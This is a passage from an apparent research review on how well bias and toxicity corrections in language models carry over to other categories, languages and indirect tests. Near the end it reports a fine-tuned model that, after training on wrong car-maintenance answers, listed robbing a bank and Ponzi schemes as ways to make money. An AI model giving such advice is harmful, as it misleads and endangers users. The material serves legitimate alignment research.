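When a sentence doesn't make clear who the pronoun refers to, even a model told to avoid bias has little to base its answer on except its usual link between occupations and pronouns, so it still favours the same answers. The placeholders hide the usual cue and the counter-stereotypes supply a competing one, which may be why they worked better. But neither was reliable. The placeholders left the correlation at 0.95 in Mistral and 0.93 in Falcon. A stronger version of the counter-stereotypes, with "all" in place of "most", gave −0.80 in Llama 3 70B, which means the link was still strong but the model now applied the stereotypes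 in reverse.

Ordinary instruction training also leaves the pattern in place. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after such training and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. Liu and colleagues took the parameter changes that BiasUnlearn had made to two base models and added them to the instruction-trained versions. The overall stereotype score fell from 65 to 54 in Mistral and from 66 to 51 in Llama. This suggests that instruction training had not moved these associations to other parts of the network, because the added changes would then probably have had little effect.

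### Shared concepts and shared formats

A correction could reach a new category through either a shared concept or a shared format, which would explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Suppose a model's representations have four coordinates: gender, religion, judging people by their group, and question format. A training question about gender is (1, 0, 0.5, 1). A religion question in the same format is (0, 1, 0.5, 1), and a story that involves religion is (0, 1, 0.5, 0). By the last-layer formula, the effect of training on the gender question is proportional to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 for the religion question and only 0.25 for the story. Four-fifths of the apparent transfer to the religion question therefore comes from the shared format.

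The contact questions were close to the first case. The training and test questions shared templates and differed mainly in the group they named, and the effect weakened when the answer words changed. In *Debias It Yourself*, training alone was closer to the second case. The model learned to write three-step explanations, but it was tested on multiple-choice questions and on the probabilities it assigned to sentences. The procedure may be general, but a model that has learned to write it out won't necessarily use it when the answer is a single letter.

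The studies also targeted different concepts. A correction about nurses can carry over to surgeons if the model has a general concept of gender, but training would have to act on something broader, such as stereotyping, to affect religious bias too. Removing a gender direction is narrower than that, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce religious bias, and it may do damage if the gender and religion directions overlap. The failures that Chand and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence against transfer from one occupation to another.

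A clearer experiment would train two copies of a model on the same questions about gender, one with corrected answers and the other with answers that have nothing to do with bias. Researchers would then test both copies on several hundred items about religion, in a format that neither had seen. Any difference between the copies would be hard to attribute to the format. The test should also include indirect questions, because a model can answer openly worded questions fairly and still rely on the stereotype elsewhere.

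## Experiments that train in English and test in other languages

When a correction spreads from gender questions to religion questions in the same format, the format may be the reason. Testing in another language removes much of this doubt, because the new prompts share few words with the training examples. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "I am emotional", which in Slovak is "Som emotívny" for a man and "Som emotívna" for a woman. A stereotype that appears in English as a choice between "he" and "she" appears in Slovak as a choice of adjective ending, which no English training example contains.

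The last layer can't easily carry a correction between languages either, because it has separate weights for each token. Training that lowers the probability of "she" and raises that of "they" barely changes the weights for the Slovak ending, which is very unlikely to appear in an English sentence. If the Slovak answer changes, training probably changed earlier layers that both languages use. The test is imperfect because related languages share names and pieces of words, and the task stays the same when the prompt is translated.

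### Toxic text in 17 languages

The best evidence of transfer between languages concerns toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenities. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a harmless continuation. They tested the models on prompts meant to provoke toxic text in 17 languages, including Arabic, Korean and Indonesian. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. The table shows how often an automatic scorer rated at least one of the 25 as toxic, averaged over the languages.

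| Model | Parameters trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | Adapters | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Adapters | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Adapters | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | Adapters | 56.8% | 23.2% |

LoRA trains only small sets of added parameters, called adapters, which here make up under 2% of the total. Li and colleagues think this explains why the rate fell less in the larger models. The rate still fell by more than half in every model, including the two Llama models, which had been trained mostly on English text.

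After the correction, the models' continuations were 13% to 37% harder for a separate language model to predict, which suggests that they were less fluent. The researchers checked only one model on knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages, and its scores hardly changed.

This is much stronger evidence than InstructGPT's French story, because the researchers counted successes and trained only on English examples about toxicity.

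### Neurons that respond to several languages

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside mGPT. Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's representation separately. Its output is a sum over many neurons:

FF(*h*) = Σ *f*(*k*ᵢ · *h*) *v*ᵢ.

The vector *k*ᵢ is the pattern that neuron *i* detects in the representation *h*. The function *f* turns the match between *k*ᵢ and *h* into a strength, which is close to zero when the match is clearly negative. The neuron then adds the vector *v*ᵢ, scaled by that strength, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

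Suppose a neuron detects the pattern (1, 0), an English insult has the representation (2, 1), and its Spanish translation has (1.5, −1). The neuron responds with strengths of about 2 and 1.5 and adds the same vector both times. If training in English shifts both representations by −2 on the first coordinate, the neuron's response drops to nearly zero in both languages, although its own vectors haven't changed.

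Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had found roughly this in GPT-2 medium, an old and mainly English model. They created the 24,576 pairs that Li and colleagues later used. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the neurons that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had together bypassed those neurons by moving the representations away from the patterns they detect. When the researchers made the detecting vectors of just seven of the neurons ten times as long, the score rose to 0.458, about where it was before DPO.

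In mGPT, Li and colleagues trained a probe for toxicity on English comments and picked the 100 of the model's 196,608 neurons whose added vectors best matched it. Of these 100, 36 were active on toxic English prompts. Some promoted words with similar meanings in several languages; one promoted both "propaganda" and the start of the same word in Cyrillic script. Toxic prompts in many other languages activated the same neurons, and after DPO in English their activity fell in every language tested. Suppressing all 36 directly in the original model reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

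These results fit the four-step argument closely. However, suppressing neurons by hand shows that they can control toxicity, but not how much of DPO's effect comes from changes in their activity.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used English prompts to measure how much of DPO's effect comes from the most toxic neurons in four models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, although nearly half of those shifts pushed towards toxicity. A few shared neurons are therefore unlikely to fully explain transfer between languages. The spread-out shifts could still act on a toxicity direction that languages share.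 Yang and colleagues matched or beat DPO by slightly adjusting about half of the neurons according to their alignment with a toxicity direction, but they tested this only in English.

### Predicting which languages benefit

If transfer depends on shared representations, a correction in English should help most in languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues tested this with 200 toxic prompts translated into each language. For each translation, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar representation was the one with the same meaning. Across languages, the share of correct matches correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity. Spanish, German and other Romance and Germanic languages did well on both measures, while toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

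A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between languages. mGPT was also trained on relatively little text in the languages that gained least, so the matching test may partly measure the model's general ability in a language.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, used the same training pairs on newer models and mostly failed to reproduce this prediction. Similarity to English predicted the fall in toxicity in Gemma 2, but not in Llama 3.1 or Aya 23, and in Aya Expanse the relationship reversed. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, predicted the fall moderately well in all the models except the two Aya ones.

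The change of measure may explain part of this failure. Neplenbroek and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between translated sentences, and cosine similarity can be high even between unrelated texts. The matching test is less sensitive to this problem because its result depends on whether the right translation is closer to the original sentence than the other sentences are.

Transfer also depends on how the model's representations of two languages are similar. Suppose a model puts gender on the first coordinate in English and on the second in Korean. "Nurse" is then (1, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Korean, and "surgeon" is (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The words have the same arrangement in both languages, but every dot product between an English and a Korean word is zero, so a last-layer correction in English would not affect the model's behaviour in Korean. In the mathematical model of *A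 theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), more training text makes the arrangements similar, but the coordinates match only if some of the text mixes the languages, and they match better when there is more of it. English and French often appear together online, which may help explain InstructGPT's French story.

Similarity between languages inside a model may be a sign of shared processing, but not enough to produce transfer. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) gave models worked examples in one language and questions in another. Similarity between the languages inside the model predicted success much better than similarity in grammar and other linguistic features. But *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that training encoders (models that process text but don't generate it) to represent languages more alike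 did not reliably improve transfer. Training for similarity often conflicted with training for the task. Similarity inside a model may also help predict how far a correction spreads within a single language.

### Gender stereotypes across languages

Toxicity may be an easy case, because toxic text contains distinctive words, whereas stereotypes depend on ordinary ones. Grammar also complicates comparing stereotypes between languages. Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models in 30 European languages by comparing the probabilities of masculine and feminine versions of the same sentence. Models often favour masculine forms whatever the sentence is about, so the researchers measured whether this preference was stronger for sentences about stereotypically male traits than for sentences about stereotypically female ones.

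Of the 16 stereotypes, 13 appeared consistently across models and languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are strong, tough, professional leaders. A shared concept of gender would produce this pattern, but so would learning the same stereotypes separately from text in each language. Larger models had stronger stereotypes, and instruction training did not consistently weaken them.

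Testing a correction in languages other than the one used for training can help to distinguish these explanations. Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on Panda, a set of about 95,000 English sentences in which someone had changed a person's gender, race or age, for example by turning "women like shopping" into "men like shopping". They then used StereoSet to measure the model's bias in English, French, German, Spanish, Korean and Turkish.

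| Type of bias | Covered by the training? | Where it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes | All six languages |
| Profession | No | Similar pattern to gender |
| Race | Yes | English, Korean, Turkish and, to some extent, Spanish |
| Religion | No | English and Spanish |

The result for gender is good evidence of a shared concept. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the correction can't have carried over to Turkish by changing how the model chooses pronouns. The fall in profession bias is also plausible, because many stereotypes about jobs are about gender. The results for race are harder to explain, since French and German are closer to English than Korean is. Translation errors may have contributed, as some of the StereoSet translations were partly automatic.

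Results differed on a translated version of BBQ, the multiple-choice test. In English, bias fell only for age and gender, but in Dutch, Spanish and Turkish most other types of bias fell too. The correction may have reached a broader concept in those languages, or it may have made the models worse at answering questions, since random guessing would also bring the bias score close to zero. Training on Panda did sharply reduce the models' ability to answer questions. The researchers limited this problem by scoring only questions that the model could answer when ordinary first names replaced the social groups.

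Preference training on another dataset, BiasDPO, barely reduced Llama 3.1's bias on StereoSet, even though the dataset covers gender, race and religion. The training reduced bias more in the two Aya models. Neplenbroek and colleagues suspect that BiasDPO was too small, since it had about 1,100 examples, compared with 25,000 in the toxicity dataset. Its content may also matter. In one example, the preferred answer supports gender sensitivity training at work and the rejected answer calls it unnecessary or patronising. A model could learn to express the preferred opinion without changing which jobs or traits it associates with women.

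English may not be the best language for making corrections. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) edited models with prompts in one language and tested them in others. German prompts reduced stereotypical gender bias the most in both German and Czech, perhaps because both languages mark gender on many words. Prompts in the tested language worked better for reducing bias in the models' representations.

### Corrections that fail in English too

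Some studies that seem to show poor transfer from English used a correction that hadn't worked in English either. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, fine-tuned models on 300 harmless sentences in one language and measured toxicity in seven. In Aya Expanse, training in Spanish cut the average toxicity score from 23 to about 13. Training in English raised the average by 2 points, but it raised toxicity in English itself by 1.4 points, so there was no successful correction to carry over. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to script and to each language's share of the pretraining text, but neither easily explains why English did worse than Spanish.

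The training method is a more likely cause. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained Aya 23 on the same toxicity examples with both DPO and fine-tuning. DPO lowered the average score for the most toxic continuation from 0.54 to 0.32, whereas fine-tuning on the harmless continuations alone raised it to 0.58. DPO directly lowers the probability of toxic text, while fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate harmless text.

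Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, had a similar problem when editing representations. They used English text to find directions linked to bias in Aya Expanse, then removed them by two methods. In English, the bias score's distance from an unbiased 50 fell only from 14.2 to 13.6 with one method and to 11.4 with the other. Bias fell slightly in French and did not fall in German or Dutch.

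The edits worked better after the researchers trained a small network on translated TED talks to map the four languages into a shared space. The score in Dutch then fell from 16.1 to 5.8 or 7.8, depending on the method. This suggests that the English directions failed partly because the model's own representations keep the languages apart. But the test used samples of only 40 sentence pairs. The mapping also compresses each representation to 128 numbers, so some of the improvement may come from lost information, which would also push the score towards 50.

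Other corrections seem to stay within one language. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) changed selected parameters using English examples. For most models, the protection weakened substantially when the researchers translated the attacks. The main exception was one editing method on Qwen2-7B.

A correction can also change the language of the answer. After DPO against toxicity in English, Llama 3.1 continued one German prompt harmlessly but in English, and overall it stayed in the prompt's language less often. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored toxicity only in continuations that were in the prompt's language, so this switch doesn't explain the fall in toxicity they measured. An English answer would still be a poor result for someone writing in German, and the researchers recommend making corrections in each language separately.

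### Later methods and refusals

Later work suggests that judgements about which answer is better carry over well from English to other languages. *CroCo* (2026) used a reward model trained on English preferences to rank answers that two models had written in other languages, and the rankings were useful in most of those languages. After preference training on these rankings, the models' open-ended answers beat the original models' answers in 28 of 30 comparisons. The two models' training examples were not all in English, so this is evidence about the reward model's concept of a good answer, but it doesn't show that training the models in English alone would be enough to improve their answers in other languages.

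Steering also works across languages, though less evenly. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) changed the sentiment of Gemma-3's output in 11 languages. A direction built only from English words succeeded 62.3% of the time in Icelandic, and one built from several languages did better. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) found that a single direction reduced political bias more evenly than a separate one for each language, provided the researchers first mapped the languages into a shared space.

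Training a model to refuse harmful requests transfers less well to languages that are rare in its training text, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). This is probably because the neurons involved in safe behaviour overlap less between these languages and widely used ones (*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, 2026). Developers may be able to increase the overlap. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) trained only the neurons behind refusals in English, using matched examples in other languages, so that harmful requests in those languages would also activate those neurons.

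## Direct and indirect tests of the same corrected models

A correction can carry over to another language and still fail on the same stereotype in English when a prompt raises it less openly. A direct test asks a model about a stereotype, for example whether it agrees that women are bad at managing people. An indirect test sets a task in which the stereotype can affect the answer, such as matching names to jobs. Many papers call the results explicit and implicit bias, the terms psychologists use for opinions people state and associations they may not notice.

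The most informative experiments run both tests on the same model before and after alignment. If training weakened the association, both scores should fall. If it only taught the model to reject stereotypes it recognises, the direct score should fall and the indirect score should not change. Testing only the aligned model can't show which happened, because the gap between its scores may have existed before alignment.

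### Matched questions about race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested Llama 3 70B directly and indirectly with 9,232 prompts. In one indirect prompt, the model sees "wallet" and "revolver" and must write "black" or "white" after each, using each colour only once. In the matching direct prompt, it must say how far it agrees that black is related to the revolver and white to the wallet. The researchers matched the two prompts for length, word order and content. Other prompts replace the weapon with an unpleasant word or a word for a guilty person.

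On the direct test, alignment cut the share of answers that accept the stereotype from 49.6% to 8.1%. An unbiased model would score 0%. On the indirect test, where random pairing would score 50%, the score rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

The indirect score depended heavily on how the prompt referred to race. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model scored 38.5%, meaning it linked the negative words more often with the white names. This change lowered the score by 53 points, almost twice as much as alignment had changed it. When the researchers kept "black" and "white" but told the model to treat them purely as colours, it scored 93.6%, about the same as without the instruction.

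Some of the change after alignment may come from the model answering more consistently. The researchers always took the model's most likely answer, so the scores don't show how strong its preference was. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, and erratic answers would pull its indirect score towards 50%. Its direct score of 49.6% is also about what it would get by agreeing at random.

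### How the model read "black" and "white"

The researchers suspected that the aligned model read the two words as colours. They checked this in the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching, which copies a representation from one run of a model into another. They asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or color, and replaced the placeholder's representation with that of "black" or "white" from one of the test prompts. They then recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed, averaged over the layers they copied from:

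race-blind score = ΔP("color") − ΔP("race").

If the copied representation raises the probability of "color" by 0.10 and lowers that of "race" by 0.09, the score is 0.19. A positive score means the model reads the word more as a colour, and a negative score more as a race.

| Words in the prompt | Aligned, indirect test | Aligned, direct test | Base, indirect test | Base, direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
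| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat them as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

On the indirect test, the aligned model represented "black" and "white" almost exactly as it did when told they were colours. On the direct test, it represented the words about equally strongly as race and as colour. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment made the model reject stereotypes when it represents race, but that the pairing task used in the indirect test doesn't make it represent race. In general, a correction tied to a concept fails when the prompt doesn't activate that concept.

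Suppose the last-layer margin for pairing "black" with "revolver" is −0.5 times a race coordinate plus 2.4 times a colour coordinate. A purely racial reading, (1, 0), then gives the stereotyped pairing a probability of 38%, and a purely colour reading, (0, 1), gives it 92%, close to the scores of the aligned 70B model. A further correction that lowers the race weight to −2 leaves the colour reading at 92%, because the remaining bias comes through the colour weight, which the correction doesn't change. If the model read the words half as race and half as colour, the same correction would lower the probability from 72% to 55%.

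This also raises doubt about whether the surviving pattern is racial bias. English uses "black" for bad moods and bad luck, and many guns are black. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever produced it. That standard is reasonable for judging how an answer affects a reader, but it doesn't establish that the model associates Black people with weapons. The result for names suggests that the aligned model mostly doesn't.

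Two further problems weaken the claim that alignment caused the colour reading. First, the patching test may not work on the base model, where the score barely moved even for names, which clearly indicate race. Another method, in which the model describes its own representations in words, did find a difference on indirect prompts, with an average of 96 race-related descriptions for the base model and 25 for the aligned one. But the average also fell on direct prompts, from 130 to 52. Second, the aligned 8B model still accepted the stereotype in 61.1% of direct tests, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model, so the researchers looked for the cause of the gap in a model that had not learned to pass the direct test.

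### Restoring the racial meaning

If reading "black" and "white" as colours causes the bias, making the model read them as races should reduce it. Sun and colleagues took the representations of the two words from the text "Race: black and white" and put them into the pairing prompts. In the aligned 8B model, this cut the indirect score from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link with weapons fell most, from 90% to 57.5%, and the link with guilt fell least, from 100% to 82.5%.

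The replacement worked best in layers 5 to 14 and did little after layer 18. This suggests that not just any disturbance would have pulled the score towards 50%, though early layers may be easier to disturb. A replacement from an unrelated text would have tested this better.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that use "black" and "white" ambiguously. One input asks whether white and black get the same consideration in the workplace, and the target answer discusses how employers treat White and Black employees. The indirect score fell to 42.4%, slightly below the unbiased 50%. When the researchers trained only adapters in the first 20 layers, the direct score also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%, and the share of biased answers on BBQ, the multiple-choice test, fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. Training all the layers cut the direct score to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give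 a clear answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the early-layer version.

This is strong evidence of transfer, because none of the training examples involved pairing words or choosing between options. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the bias, because many of the target answers describe discrimination. The model may have learned to mention unfairness whenever the two words appear, as well as learning that they refer to race.

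### Suppressing a behaviour or changing the association

Training can improve a model's answers either by changing a learned association or by suppressing it, so that the model keeps the association but doesn't express it in some situations. A suppressed association can return in any prompt that doesn't trigger the suppression. DPO's effect on toxic text was largely suppression, since the training left the neurons that promote toxic words almost unchanged.

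In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked both kinds of bias during preference training. They trained two small Llama 3.2 models with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons of harmful and harmless answers, and tested them every 100 steps. Direct bias fell almost to zero, while indirect bias stayed within a narrow range. This is what we would expect from suppression, but indirect bias did not rise as it did in Sun and colleagues' study.

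They also tested six finished models. In the indirect test, the model completes a sentence about two attributes, such as two jobs, by filling two gaps from a list of ten words, five for each social group. In the direct test, it rates how much it agrees with the completed stereotype. The table shows the share of stereotyped answers, with the indirect score first.

| Model | Gender and jobs | Gender, career and family | Race and good or bad words |
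|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.00 / 0.38 | 0.94 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.38 | 0.46 / 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 0.14 | 0.37 / 0.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 / 0.20 | 0.74 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.00 |

A model that picked two of the ten words at random would match the stereotype 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). Several of the race scores are close to that, so they are weak evidence of bias. The gender scores are far above it. The researchers chose jobs that are mostly male or mostly female in US labour statistics, so a model could score highly by accurately guessing who does each job. But when the models were asked openly about the statement, they didn't agree with it, even though the same facts applied.

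The gender results don't fit the explanation that the concept was inactive. A model can only match women's names to mostly female jobs if it has read gender from the names, so the concept of gender must be active when it gives the stereotyped answer. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found that seven models showed no bias when asked openly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. This result is also hard to explain by an inactive concept, because neither "transgender" nor "cisgender" is ambiguous. In these cases, training may have tied the correction to something narrower than gender, such as a request for an opinion about a group.

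### Bias against a dialect

Dialect provides a more natural test of whether corrections reach an unmentioned stereotype. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like, without ever mentioning race. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

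GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked African American English most strongly with adjectives including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which American students had also applied to African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the strongest associations with the dialect were all negative, but when the prompt named African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain the results.

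*Aligning to What* tested whether training produces this gap by applying preference training to open models. For each trait *t*, it compared the probabilities that a model gives the trait after *n* pairs of texts with the same meaning:

score(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [ P(*t* | African American Englishᵢ) / P(*t* | standard Englishᵢ) ].

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first text in every pair and 1% after the second, its score is log 2, or 0.69. After DPO on Llama 3 8B, the scores rose by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Nearly every trait, good or bad, moved by about the same amount, so the pattern of associations was almost unchanged. When prompts named a race, the changes varied much more from trait to trait, with a standard deviation of 0.232.

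That contrast depends on matching the meanings of the texts. With unrelated tweets in the two dialects, the standard deviation was 0.201, almost as large as for prompts that named a race. In the original pattern, Llama 3 linked both very good and very bad traits with African American English and neutral ones with standard English, so its associations with African American English weren't simply negative.

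The pattern largely persisted with two other preference methods, longer training, different preference datasets, and training on 74,806 examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions before DPO made the associations harder to change. Meta's own aligned version of Llama 3, which had much more training, came closer to treating good and bad traits alike, but it linked almost every trait more strongly with standard English.

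These experiments trained only adapters, using data on general helpfulness and harmlessness, so, like the InstructGPT result, they don't test a correction aimed at the stereotype itself.

### Political opinions that survive alignment

Direct evidence of suppression has to come from inside a model. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on political topics. Asked to continue "Medicare for All would", the base model called the policy a disaster, while the aligned model described it neutrally. But a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress could use the aligned model's representations to distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets, scoring 0.935, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

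Tam then scored 84 short prompts along the probe's direction. The scores spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the aligned model. Five internal features linked to partisan talking points were sometimes active in the base model, but none was active on any of the prompts in the aligned model. Steering with two of these features changed the base model's text, in one case making it call diversity programmes "a joke", but the aligned model's text stayed balanced.

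Tam concludes that alignment cut the connection between the partisan information and the output. The probe supports the claim that the information survived. The claim that the connection was cut is less secure. Earlier work had made the aligned model write partisan text by steering along the whole partisan direction, so some connection must remain. The probe also came from the aligned model, so its direction may not mean the same thing in the base model. The study covers only one small model.

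In this case, leaving a concept inactive helped, because the partisan features cause the unwanted text and the model writes neutrally when they are inactive. In the pairing task, race seems to trigger the correction while colour causes the unwanted answer, so the bias remains when the concept of race is inactive. A developer who wants to make a model "blind" to a concept therefore needs to know whether that concept causes the unwanted behaviour or helps the model avoid it.

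### What an indirect score measures

Most indirect tests of language models follow the word-association test from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scoring:

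score = (share of one category's words given to its stereotypical group) + (the same share for the other category) − 1.

When GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects, it gave "girl" to five of the seven humanities and "boy" to five of the seven sciences, so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When it sorted a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, it gave "white" to all the pleasant ones and "black" to all the unpleasant ones, so its score was 1, the maximum.

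Bai and colleagues found bias in 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight aligned models. One of them, GPT-4, had done well on direct tests, and had correctly answered 98% of the BBQ questions whose answer wasn't in the text. Later work found similar associations in medicine. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average bias score of 0.38. More capable models scored higher, with 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the small Qwen3-0.6B.

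Critics can reply that such scores may be weak evidence of harm. Pairing "girl" with "literature" hurts nobody by itself, and because the task has no neutral option, a slight preference that would disappear in any realistic context can produce a high score. A model may also treat the task as a question about which words usually go together, which would make the stereotyped answer correct. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairs when prompted to reconsider them. This is equally consistent with a model that had the concept of bias but wasn't using it and with one that had interpreted the first task differently.

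Wording causes further trouble. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six models for pronouns for people with features such as long hair or a moustache. Some prompts mentioned gender or gave an instruction, as tests of bias often do, and others didn't. They measured the change between two wordings as

½ Σ | P₁(*g*) − P₂(*g*) |,

where *g* is "he", "she" or "they". If "he" falls from 60% to 30% and "they" rises from 20% to 50%, the change is 0.3. Most models averaged about 0.5. Prompts that looked more like tests of gender bias made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When the researchers reworded two published tests to make gender more prominent, the bias scores shifted significantly and sometimes reversed.

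These results cast doubt on any single bias score, whether direct or indirect. They also support the idea that corrections depend on cues in the prompt, because mentioning gender moved the models towards the neutral answers that developers encourage. The models may have learned that "they" is common in texts that discuss gender, and Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models detect that they are being tested. The study had no base models for comparison, so it can't show whether alignment caused the effect.

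A larger comparison shows that the categories "direct" and "indirect" are too broad. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models seven tasks covering nine types of bias, including caste and accent. In four of the models, the average stereotype score was higher on the direct tasks, although the researchers conclude that alignment hides stereotypes in direct tasks and leaves them in indirect ones. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotype in 99.6% of its answers on a fill-in-the-blank task but in only 7% on an association test, and the researchers class both as indirect. The association test told models to answer "based on common societal perceptions", so a stereotyped answer followed the instructions.

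Their figures on refusals are more convincing. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 13.6% of prompts about race with a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. A model might therefore decline to call a low-caste person "polluted" but readily call a Brahmin "pure". We would expect this pattern if developers train models against insults. For example, praise for another group would have passed InstructGPT's check for denigration.

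### From word pairs to decisions

Decisions about people are a better guide to harm than word pairs, so Bai and colleagues also gave the same eight models a decision task for each stereotype. In one, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagrees that women are bad at managing people. Decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but less strongly than word pairs. The models also refused 20% of the decisions and none of the word-pairing tasks, so the correction did affect some of the decisions.

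The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model's word pairs predicted its decisions better than embedding-based measures. However, the researchers calculated this by putting both tasks in one prompt, so the model's word pairs were already in its context when it made the decisions. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it divided two roles between two people. Comparing people is common in hiring, but dividing a wedding workshop and a management workshop between a man and a woman forces a choice, much as the word test does.

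Dialect affected decisions too. Hofmann and colleagues found that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. The models judged each speaker from a single tweet, so these results show that the association can influence a judgement, but not how much it would matter alongside a full application or body of evidence.

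The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks involve the most realistic decisions here, and their gaps favoured Black candidates and women. The word-association scores would predict the opposite, so word pairs are not a reliable guide to the direction of a hiring bias. The hiring results do match the aligned Llama model's answers when Sun and colleagues used names. But the résumés in the hiring experiments signalled race through names or colleges. A cover letter in African American English would signal it without either, and the dialect results suggest that the bias could then disadvantage the applicant.

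## Experiments on how far narrow training spreads

Corrections to stereotypes often move test scores by only a few points, which makes it hard to tell how far they have spread. Spread is easier to see in experiments that teach a model to behave badly, because the resulting behaviour is extreme and ordinary models almost never show it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong answers about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

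These experiments test how far training on a few prompts changes the answers to others, and corrections depend on the same effect. In the learning-dynamics formula, the term for what two prompts share doesn't depend on whether the trained behaviour is good or bad. But good and bad behaviour may involve different concepts, so the wide spread of a bad behaviour doesn't guarantee that a good one will spread as far.

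### Emergent misalignment

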